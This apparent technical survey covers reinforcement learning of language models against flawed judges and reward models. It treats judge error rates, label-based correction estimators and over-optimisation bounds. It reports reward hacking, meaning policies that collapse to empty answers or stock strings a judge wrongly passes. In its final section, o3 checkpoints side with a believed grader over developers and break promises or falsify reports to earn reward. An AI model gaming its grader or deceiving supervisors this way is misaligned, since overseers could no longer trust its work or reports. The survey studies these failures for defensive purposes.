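Gupta and Joshi find that judges err mainly by passing wrong answers, whereas rule-based checkers err mainly by failing correct ones. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while an LLM judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. If the errors were random, the judge's lower J would only slow training. But they also report that a policy trained on a fine-tuned judge stopped improving on the true reward around step 450 while the judge's ratings continued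 to rise. With a rule-based checker, the only harm was that the policy's final accuracy was lower than it could have been.

Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise in their survey, found that some judges could pass a response containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening. Llama-3-70B passed such responses 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment in the survey, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

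Fine-tuning a judge on the tricks that a policy has found can help. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But a new search found other short strings that the retrained judges passed 9% to 31% of the time.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier models together provide about as much information as two independent judges. A majority vote can remove much of the random error, but it keeps any bias that most of the judges share.

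## Correct a wrong judge with a few trusted labels

With trusted labels for a small random sample of the policy's answers, a trainer can measure how the judge's errors change the update and cancel that effect. The trainer doesn't need to know what the errors are. The method works even when they are systematic, whereas correcting pass/fail verdicts by their estimated error rates works only for random errors.

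### The judge-plus-correction estimator

Writing the true reward as the judge's rating plus whatever the judge got wrong, r* = r̂ + (r* − r̂), splits the policy gradient in two:

E[s r*] = E[s r̂] + E[s (r* − r̂)].

The first term needs only the judge's ratings, so the trainer can estimate it from a large number of answers. The second needs trusted labels, and the trainer estimates it from a few. With N judged answers and a separate random sample of n answers that have both a rating and a label, the estimator is

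(1/N) Σ s r̂ + (1/n) Σ s (r* − r̂),

where the first sum runs over the judged answers and the second over the labelled ones. Its expected value is E[s r̂] + E[s r*] − E[s r̂] = E[s r*] for any judge at all, including one that returns random numbers. The judge's accuracy affects only how noisy the estimate is.

The evaluator that overrates the toy policy's hedged answer by 1.5 shows the correction at work. On its own it reverses the update, to (−0.015, −0.210, 0.225). The policy gives the hedged answer half the time, and that answer's score vector is (−0.3, −0.2, 0.5), so the correction averages

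0.5 × (−1.5) × (−0.3, −0.2, 0.5) = (0.225, 0.150, −0.375).

Adding the two gives (0.210, −0.060, −0.150), the true gradient.

### How many labels a judge is worth

Take one component of the gradient and suppose that s r* has variance 1. The average over 100 trusted labels then has an error variance of 1/100 = 0.01. Suppose the judge's contribution, s r̂, also has variance 1, and the residual s (r* − r̂) has variance 0.25. With 10,000 independent judged answers, the error variance of the combined estimate is

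1/10,000 + 0.25/100 = 0.0001 + 0.0025 = 0.0026.

Without the judge, the trainer would need about 385 labels instead of 100 to do as well. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from those 100 labels, so having the judge rate more answers hardly helps.

Rearranging the estimator shows where the saving comes from:

(average of s r* over the labelled answers) − [(average of s r̂ over the labelled answers) − (average of s r̂ over the judged answers)].

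The bracket has an expected value of zero, so subtracting it adds no bias. It measures how far the labelled sample differs from a typical one by chance. If the sample happens to raise the judge's average, it has probably raised the average of s r* too, and the subtraction brings that back down. Statisticians call a zero-mean quantity used this way a control variate. An ordinary baseline multiplied by the score vector is another example.

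The subtraction backfires if the judge's ratings have little to do with the labels. When s r* and s r̂ both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the residual variance is 2 − 2ρ, which is above 1 for any ρ below 0.5. The trainer would then do better to ignore the judge. The remedy is to multiply the bracket by a coefficient λ, which leaves the expected value unchanged. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the value that minimises the variance:

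λ = (C/σ_f²) × N/(N + n),

where C is the covariance of s r* and s r̂, and σ_f² is the variance of s r̂. The table uses 100 labels and 10,000 judged answers, as before. Labels alone give 0.0100.

| Correlation ρ | Error variance with λ = 1 | Error variance with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.0026 | 0.0024 |
| 0.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0075 |
| 0.2 | 0.0161 | 0.0096 |
| 0 | 0.0201 | 0.0100 |
| −0.5 | 0.0301 | 0.0075 |

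With the best coefficient λ, a useless judge does no harm, and a judge that tends to get things backwards helps. The coefficient also corrects errors of scale. If a judge's ratings are exactly ten times the true reward, the error variance is 0.82 at λ = 1, which is 82 times the variance from using the labels alone, but only 0.0001 at λ ≈ 0.1.

Frankel and colleagues point out that, even with the best coefficient, judging more answers cannot reduce the error variance below its limit of (1 − ρ²)/n. A judge can therefore make each label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.3 at 0.875 and about 10 at 0.95. The relevant correlation is between contributions to the gradient, so it can differ from one parameter to the next. Random disagreement among labellers lowers the correlation, because no judge can predict that disagreement.

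In practice the trainer has to estimate λ. If the estimate comes from the same labels that λ then multiplies, it depends on the noise in those labels, and the update is no longer exactly unbiased. Using the previous batch's estimate avoids this.

### Baselines that depend on the answer

Reinforcement learning researchers reached the same estimator by asking whether a baseline could depend on the answer. Unlike a baseline that depends only on the prompt, a baseline b(x, y) usually doesn't cancel, so the trainer has to add back what the subtraction removed:

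E[s r*] = E[s (r* − b)] + E[s b].

With b = r̂, this is the judge-plus-correction identity. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) combine this identity with the compatibility theorem. They fit the compatible critic to the remainder, r* − b, and add b to the critic's output to get the rating. The update is then exact for any b, such as a rough prediction from an expert's model of the environment. Their note gives a short proof and no experiments.

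Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, had already tried the idea on simulated robots. Their baseline is a straight-line approximation to a learned critic, so the program can compute the added-back term from the critic's slope instead of estimating it from samples. Using the variance of the advantages as a simpler stand-in for the variance of the gradient, they showed that the best coefficient leaves a share 1 − ρ² of it. The critic can therefore be inaccurate as long as it is correlated with the truth. On HalfCheetah, a running task, a cautious version of Q-Prop reached an average reward of 4,000 with about a tenth of the samples needed by TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

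A later check of the code changed the explanation for these gains. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that the program divided the residual term by its standard deviation but not the judge's term that was added back, so the two no longer summed to the true gradient. Suppose the judge's term is 0.30 and the residual term is −0.40, for a true value of −0.10. Dividing only the residual term by a standard deviation of 2 makes it −0.20, so the update becomes +0.10, which has the wrong sign.

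The mistake helped Q-Prop. The published code beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a harder walking task, while a version that rescaled both terms did about as well as TRPO. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, all three were nearly equal. *Interpolated Policy Gradient* (2017), Q-Prop's successor, was designed to mix in biased estimates, but Tucker and colleagues found the same uneven scaling in its code.

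They also explain why the unbiased version gained so little. The noise in a gradient estimate comes from which states the policy visits, which action it picks there, and what happens afterwards. An answer-dependent baseline can remove only the noise from the choice of action. In their robot tasks, with complete returns, what happened afterwards added much more noise than that choice did, and the learned baselines were too inaccurate to beat an ordinary baseline. A value function that accounted for the time left in the episode helped more.

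The method may be better suited to language-model training. The judge rates a finished answer, and the only randomness after that point is the labeller's inconsistency, so a good judge could in principle remove most of the noise within each prompt.

### What can break the guarantee

The labelled answers have to be a random sample from the current policy, or at least a sample drawn with known probabilities. A trainer who labels one in 10 long answers and one in 100 short answers can weight the residuals by 10 and 100 respectively. But weighting cannot correct for answers that have no chance of being labelled. If people label only the answers that the judge scores with low confidence, for example, its high-confidence mistakes stay in the update.

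This means the method needs many labels in on-policy training. At 100 labels per update, a run of 500 updates needs 50,000. Reusing old labels means reweighting them by probability ratios, which are as unstable here as in Ackermann and colleagues' refits. Training a reward model or running DPO on a fixed dataset is easier, because the distribution of pairs doesn't change and the same labels can be used throughout.

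The judge must also not have been trained on the labels that correct it. If a developer fine-tunes a judge on the 100 labelled answers until it reproduces every label, all the residuals are zero, so the judge's errors on every other answer enter the update uncorrected. Tucker and colleagues found a milder case in published code that fitted an answer-dependent baseline to the current batch before using it. Cross-fitting solves the problem. The developer splits the labels in half, fits one copy of the judge to each half, corrects each copy with the half it was not fitted to, and averages the two estimates. An off-the-shelf judge that was not trained on the labels doesn't need cross-fitting.

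Clipping the judge's ratings is harmless as long as the program uses the clipped ratings in both terms, because this is equivalent to using a different judge. Clipping the residuals, however, can leave part of the judge's error uncorrected. If the program limited them to between −1 and 1, it would correct only two thirds of the 1.5-point error on the hedged answer.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, Frankel and colleagues normalise the trusted labels and the judge's ratings separately, then combine the resulting gradients. This gives an unbiased estimate of the update that GRPO would make with trusted labels, which is not quite the policy gradient. Mixing the two kinds of rating before normalising gives a different update, without that guarantee. The method needs a trusted label for every answer in a labelled group.

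### Prediction-powered training

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues built a general statistical method on the same correction and called it prediction-powered inference. It uses a small labelled sample and a model's predictions on a large unlabelled one to estimate a quantity such as an average, with a valid confidence interval. A follow-up, PPI++, added the coefficient λ. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind prediction-powered inference to survey sampling in the 1970s.

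Researchers have since widely used the method to evaluate AI systems with both human and judge ratings. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of this work assumes that earlier results do not affect which items get labeled, though some newer versions drop that assumption.

PP-SSL, which Shoham and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the correction to the gradient at every training step and adjusts λ during training. Frankel and colleagues tested it on language models against three alternatives: training on the trusted labels alone, pooling them with the judge's labels as if both were equally good, and their own method, ABC-Align, which deliberately accepts some bias. The table shows how often the model trained with each method picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs.

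| Model trained | Judge | Share with trusted labels | Labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Agrees with people 82% of the time | 5% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Reward model | Agrees 66% of the time | 5% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reward model | Random, agrees 50% of the time | 5% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| Policy, with DPO | 10% of correct labels flipped | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
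| Policy, with DPO | 10% of correct labels flipped | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

PP-SSL behaves roughly as the theory predicts. It gains from a decent judge and loses nothing with a random one, whereas pooling a random judge's labels lowers performance by 11 points. Pooling was competitive when the judge was very accurate, with only 5% of its labels flipped. Tuning λ during training was imperfect. In one comparison, the automatic rule reached about 64%, while a fixed coefficient of about 0.6 reached 67%.

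ABC-Align applies only a fraction a of the correction, which leaves a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the length of the judge's bias. With unlimited judged answers, the fraction that minimises the squared error of a single update is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where S/n is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can reach. In the example with a correlation of 0.875, S/n is 0.0023. If the judge's bias on that component is only 0.02, the best a is 0.15 and the squared error falls to 0.0003, because the correction would mostly add noise. If the bias is 0.2, the best a is 0.94 and accepting some bias gains almost nothing.

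This calculation covers only one update. Over a whole run, the convergence bound that Frankel and colleagues prove keeps a bias term unless a approaches 1. A policy that learns to exploit the judge would make that term grow, so the unbiased version is safer for long runs. Part of ABC-Align's lead also needs another explanation, because it beat the labels alone by 5 points even with a random judge, whose ratings contain no information about people's preferences. The extra term may have acted as regularisation.

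The test closest to ordinary reinforcement learning used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics. An answer-checking program supplied the trusted labels, and a reward model rated the remaining prompts. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of held-out problems when 5% of prompts had trusted labels, and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and the other two methods scored lower still.

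### Doubly robust preference training

The correction also applies to preference datasets, which contain a limited number of human comparisons, because a model can predict as many more as the trainer wants. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call their version variance-reduced preference optimisation, or VRPO. To train a reward model or a DPO policy, VRPO takes the usual loss on the human labels, subtracts the loss on the same pairs using labels predicted by a second preference model, and adds the loss using that model's labels on fresh pairs from the policy that wrote the data. The last two terms cancel on average if the fresh pairs come from the same distribution as the human-labelled pairs.

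Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO lowers the variance of the fitted parameters when the model being trained is too simple to represent people's preferences, provided the second model predicts those preferences well. When the trained model is adequate, VRPO gives no gain in the limit of large samples. On assistant dialogues, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. The improvement on summaries of Reddit posts was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a poor match between the policy they sampled from and the policy that generated the data.

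Variance reduction may not explain all of this. In a simulation where the trained model was adequate, VRPO still did better than DPO, even when its second model was built from DPO's own fitted reward. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences badly, a problem that changing the loss could fix for reasons unrelated to noise.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) corrects the policy's estimated win rate against a reference policy. A preference model predicts how often the current policy's answers would win. The method then adds the prediction errors on human-labelled pairs, each multiplied by π(y)/π_ref(y) because the reference policy wrote those answers. The estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are right, which is what "doubly robust" means. If both are slightly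 wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of the two errors, so two errors of 10% cause a bias of around 1%.

They checked this on a policy that writes positive film reviews and has a true win rate of 0.681. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers between 0 and 1, the estimate still became accurate with enough comparisons, as long as the reference policy was right. When the reference policy was also wrong, the error barely shrank after 800 comparisons.

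GPT-4o preferred Reddit summaries from a policy trained with the method to those from seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On assistant dialogues, the method beat PPO 57% of the time when both used the same Bradley–Terry preference model, so the correction probably made up for some of that model's errors. The version used in training clips the probability ratios to keep them from growing too large, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

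### Unbiased for whom?

The correction removes the judge's departures from the labellers but keeps any bias that the labellers share.

Xia and colleagues' experiments illustrate the distinction because their trusted labels for summaries and dialogues came from a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, instead of people. They deliberately biased the judges, for example toward long summaries, until the judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Their debiased DPO estimates the effect of the judge's errors from trusted labels on 20% of the data, then subtracts it. Haiku and GPT-6-luna, a model not used in training, then each compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers.

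| Task and grader | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6-luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogues, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogues, GPT-6-luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closes a quarter to two fifths of the gap to full trusted labelling. The 95% margins are about 1.1 points for summaries and 1.9 for dialogues, and they exclude variation between training runs, so the dialogue gains are uncertain. With trusted labels on only 5% of the data, the gain on summaries was 2.4 points when Haiku graded and 0.4 when GPT-6-luna graded.

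The results differ more between graders for a second method, which samples new answers during training. On summaries, its correction raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as grader but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% with GPT-6-luna. The method also weights old answers by clipped probability ratios. Allowing a wider range of weights should reduce the bias, but it lowered the win rate by about one point with Haiku and 1.6 points with GPT-6-luna, perhaps because the correction became noisier.

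## Decide how far to train before the direction changes

A fixed evaluator can improve a policy at first and harm it later, because each update changes which answers the policy gives, and so changes the score vectors and the covariance between ratings and true rewards. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

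### The example's full course

The evaluator with the wrong favourite shows the whole pattern. It rates the wrong, correct and partly correct answers at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. With a separate parameter for every answer, natural-gradient training for a time t gives

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(t r̂(y)).

| t | Wrong | Correct | Partly correct | Average rating | True reward | Covariance |
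|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.481 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.542 | 0.05 |
| 4.4 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.594 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.534 | −0.01 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.594 near t = 4.4, then falls towards 0.5 as the partly correct answer takes over. The average rating rises throughout, so it can't be used to find the peak. At the start, half the answers are wrong, and replacing them with either correct or partly correct ones raises the true reward. By the peak, only 8% are wrong, and further training mostly replaces correct answers with partly correct ones.

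The correct answer starts to lose probability much earlier, around t = 1.7, when the policy's average rating rises above that answer's rating of 0.6. A developer who tracked the share of fully correct answers would see the problem long before the average true reward fell.

A KL penalty leads to the same family of policies. The policy that maximises E[r̂] − β KL(π‖π₀) is proportional to π₀ exp(r̂/β), so t = 1/β. The best β here is about 0.23. With β = 1, the true reward ends at 0.481. With β = 0.1, it ends at 0.534, below a peak that the policy may have passed during training. A language model's answers share parameters, so real training follows this path only approximately.

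### A guarantee from correlation

How far can a policy safely move if all we know is how well ratings and true rewards correlate at the start? Subtract the mean from both and divide by the standard deviation, using answers from the reference policy. Call the results u for the rating and v for the true reward, and let ρ be their correlation. Write E₀ for an average over the reference policy's answers and

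ℓ(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

for the relative change in an answer's probability. The new policy's rating gain is a = E₀[ℓ u], its true gain is E₀[ℓ v], and D = E₀[ℓ²] is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved.

Now split v and ℓ into a part that follows the rating and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) z, ℓ = au + m.

The remainder z has mean square 1 and m has mean square D − a². The cross terms vanish, which leaves

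true gain = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) E₀[m z] ≥ ρa − √(1 − ρ²) √(D − a²).

The inequality holds because the average product of two quantities is never below minus the product of their root mean squares.

For ρ = 0.6 and a rating gain of a = 0.2 standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is 0.12 at D = 0.04. It reaches zero at D = a²/(1 − ρ²) = 0.0625. At D = 0.09 it is −0.06, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee shrinks when the policy moves in directions that don't raise the rating, because the true reward may fall in those directions.

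Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a similar bound:

true gain ≥ (a − √((1 − ρ²) D)) / ρ.

It gives 0.067 at D = 0.04 and −0.067 at D = 0.09. The two bounds reach zero at the same D, but the one derived above is never lower. The other bound also covers tasks with many steps, where D compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

Both bounds soon become useless for language models. A KL divergence of K nats implies that D is at least e^K − 1. At 10 nats and ρ = 0.6, the rating would have to rise by about 119 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. With a more plausible gain of 2 standard deviations, the guarantee no longer holds by 2 nats. The policies that Feng and colleagues trained ended 15 to 35 nats from their reference. Many such policies do improve, but the starting correlation alone isn't enough to guarantee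 it.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training objective, which is the rating minus λ√D, where λ is the standard deviation of the ratings times √(1 − ρ²). A weaker correlation ρ therefore makes the penalty stronger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

In the three-answer example ρ is 0.70 and λ is 0.20, and the policy that maximises this objective has a true reward of 0.69. No KL penalty gives a true reward above 0.594. Chi-squared divergence penalises making an answer many times more likely than before much more heavily than KL does, so this policy can remove the wrong answers without putting as much probability on the overrated one.

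Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a chatbot and four simulated control tasks, including the traffic task in which Pan and colleagues' larger policies stranded a car on the slip road. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
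| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started, even though the ratings and true rewards were correlated at first.

The insulin task shows why the penalty should cover states as well as actions. The flawed reward counts the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less insulin at each step. Each action stays close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The same could happen to an AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions. In that setting, chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation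 between the KL runs.

These numbers show each penalty at its best, because each entry uses whichever strength gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would have to guess which strength to use.

### Why the path bends

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain over-optimisation geometrically. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is then a linear function of the point, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Steepest ascent on the ratings moves in a straight line until it hits a side, where a probability has reached zero and can't go lower. It then has to turn and follow that side. If the ratings and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises until the first turn, but may fall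 after a turn.

With three answers, the possible policies form a triangle. The directions of the ratings and the true reward are 55 degrees apart. Steepest ascent in the triangle lowers the probability of the wrong answer to zero, at which point the correct answer has probability 0.35, the partly correct one has 0.65 and the true reward is 0.67. The only way left to raise the rating is to move along the edge towards the partly correct answer, which lowers the true reward to 0.5. (The peak is higher than on the natural-gradient path because this path removes the wrong answer sooner.)

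Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on that angle. Training stops when the rating gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. In the triangle, the largest value is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.41. The policy gains 0.50 per unit on the first stretch but only 0.21 along the edge, so the rule stops it at the corner. They prove that no true reward within angle θ of the ratings decreases before training stops.

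They tried this on small random environments such as grid worlds and decision trees, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The rule prevented every fall, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the rule may not prevent a fall. For a language model, nobody can compute the distances exactly because there are too many possible answers.

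### Rare answers with very high ratings

An evaluator can rate the reference policy's answers almost perfectly and still ruin a policy trained on its ratings. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer half the time, and that answer's true reward and rating are both 1. Once in a million samples, it gives a worthless answer that the evaluator rates at 2. If every other rating is right, the mean squared error is 0.000004, yet the policy that maximises the ratings gives only the worthless answer. On the natural-gradient path, the worthless answer becomes more likely than the good one at about t = 13, or β = 0.08.

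Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low average error on the training data doesn't guarantee that the optimised policy comes close to the best one, because optimisation can concentrate on answers that the data barely cover. Skalse and colleagues showed that the only non-constant ratings that are safe under every possible change of policy are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does (recounted by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

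A KL penalty discourages rare answers, but not always enough. If the reference model gives an answer with probability q and the policy gives it a fraction α of the time, this adds about α log(α/q) nats to the KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a rating above x is 1/x². A policy can raise its average rating by about 10 by giving answers rated above x a fraction 10/x of the time. This adds 0.08 nats at x = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at x = 1,000,000. As x grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the policy keeps the rating gain. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so the true reward need not improve at all.

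*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such policies exist whenever the ratings are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme rating falls more slowly than any exponential. This doesn't work with a light tail. For example, if the chance of a rating above x is e^(−x), the same gain requires about 10 nats however large x is. The paper also proves that if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

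Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The ratings of answers from a Llama chat model looked light-tailed. An automated search for token sequences with extreme ratings found nothing dangerous. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average rating by 0.03. These results are reassuring about heavy tails, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. A judge that grades from 0 to 1 can't have a heavy tail at all, but training against such a judge can still take a policy past its peak, as the three-answer example shows.

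### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the rise and fall on language models in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth, and the experimenters trained policies on smaller reward models fitted to its preferences. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

d (A − B log d), where d = √KL,

and A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = A/B − 1. The formula returns to zero at log d = A/B, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.

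The 2022 curves don't show how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues answer this for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Picking the best of n answers gains about σ√(2 log n) and moves the policy about log n nats, so moving it K nats gains at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and choosing among answers that nobody compared is guesswork. The gain therefore stops growing when K reaches roughly log M, and ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3 nats.

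They tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that each smaller model could reach rose linearly with √log M. This fitted the results far better than a linear rise with M or √M, though log M fitted almost as well. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the variety of prompts may have mattered more than the number of comparisons. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one.

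*What Broke & Why* (2026) includes a training log of such a decline. The training score, which rewarded an agent's behaviour, kept rising to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% around step 500 to 19.9% around step 1,000. The agent's answers looked busy, well grounded and neatly formatted. Doubling the maximum length did not help, because the fault was in the reward.

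### Smaller steps, penalties and stopping early

Smaller steps help when an update overshoots, but they don't change where the true reward peaks. In the three-answer example, halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates needed to reach t = 4.4, and the true reward then falls as before.

Checking each step is not enough either if the check relies on the same evaluator. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a method that compares the policies before and after a proposed change and rejects changes that look harmful. Comparing policies one gradient step apart did not reliably prevent reward hacking. By the time the behaviour changed, the critic and the reward model already gave the new behaviour higher scores. The method worked better when it simulated several updates before comparing the policies.

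A KL penalty and early stopping often have the same effect. On the natural-gradient path, they select from the same policies. In the 2022 experiments, runs with and without a penalty had about the same true reward at a given KL divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. With a penalty, though, the policy stays near one point, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at a brief peak. Either way, choosing the point requires some true rewards.

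The starting policy is little help in deciding how far to train. In *SimHack* (2026), some policies that exploited the evaluator more often before training took longer to reach the point of exploiting it most of the time, while others that rarely exploited it at first found the exploit and quickly used it more. The same policy could also start exploiting the evaluator at very different times under different training settings, so a stopping point that worked for one run may not suit the next.

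### Refitting on the policy's new answers

Refitting the evaluator can move the peak. In the three-answer example, the evaluator's mistake is in how it compares the correct and partly correct answers. If annotators compare random answers from the starting policy, this pair makes up 19% of the comparisons between different answers. If they compare answers from the policy at t = 4.4, it makes up 71%. Labels collected at that point are therefore more concentrated on the error that is about to make the policy worse.

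The 2022 formula predicts that if a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal stages and refits before each, the final gain rises by B d log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that A and B stay the same and that the stages' distances add up to d.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of refitting, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 and 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. The true reward improved from round to round, but the gains flattened after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

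Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest preferences or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds did worse. More data probably explains much of the difference, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the end. With the smaller reward models, averaging old and new ones did no better than using the latest one alone.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model. In one such set-up, the average true reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Prolonged training had made the policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives for a corrected evaluator to reinforce. A developer who plans to refit the evaluator should do so before the true reward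 falls, and keep the earlier checkpoints.

### When the policy learns what its grader wants

An error on an answer that the policy never gives has no effect on training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this in a small simulated policy, where a trait that correlates with the reward spreads even if nobody rewards it directly, but only if some answers already have it. Training can also change what the policy knows how to do, which can lead it to give answers that the reward model or judge gets wrong. For example, a model that learns to work out what its grader rewards could exploit the grader's flaws on a new task without first finding them by chance.

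*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Normally, a model that follows the grader's preferences gives the same answers as one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. According to one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies write code the way their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership.

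On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with the leadership, the users or EU law. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed little during training.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

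| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty earned reward, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On one coding-style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

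The evidence is limited because the beliefs were artificial and the o3 checkpoints came from a single run. The experiments don't show that siding with the grader caused any particular fall in true reward during training. But they suggest how a policy could turn bad after many good updates. If the grader is right on every training task, pleasing it and doing the task well earn the same reward, so even exact updates can't favour one motive over the other. The difference between the motives appears only when the model meets a grader that makes mistakes.

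## Test an evaluator before and during training

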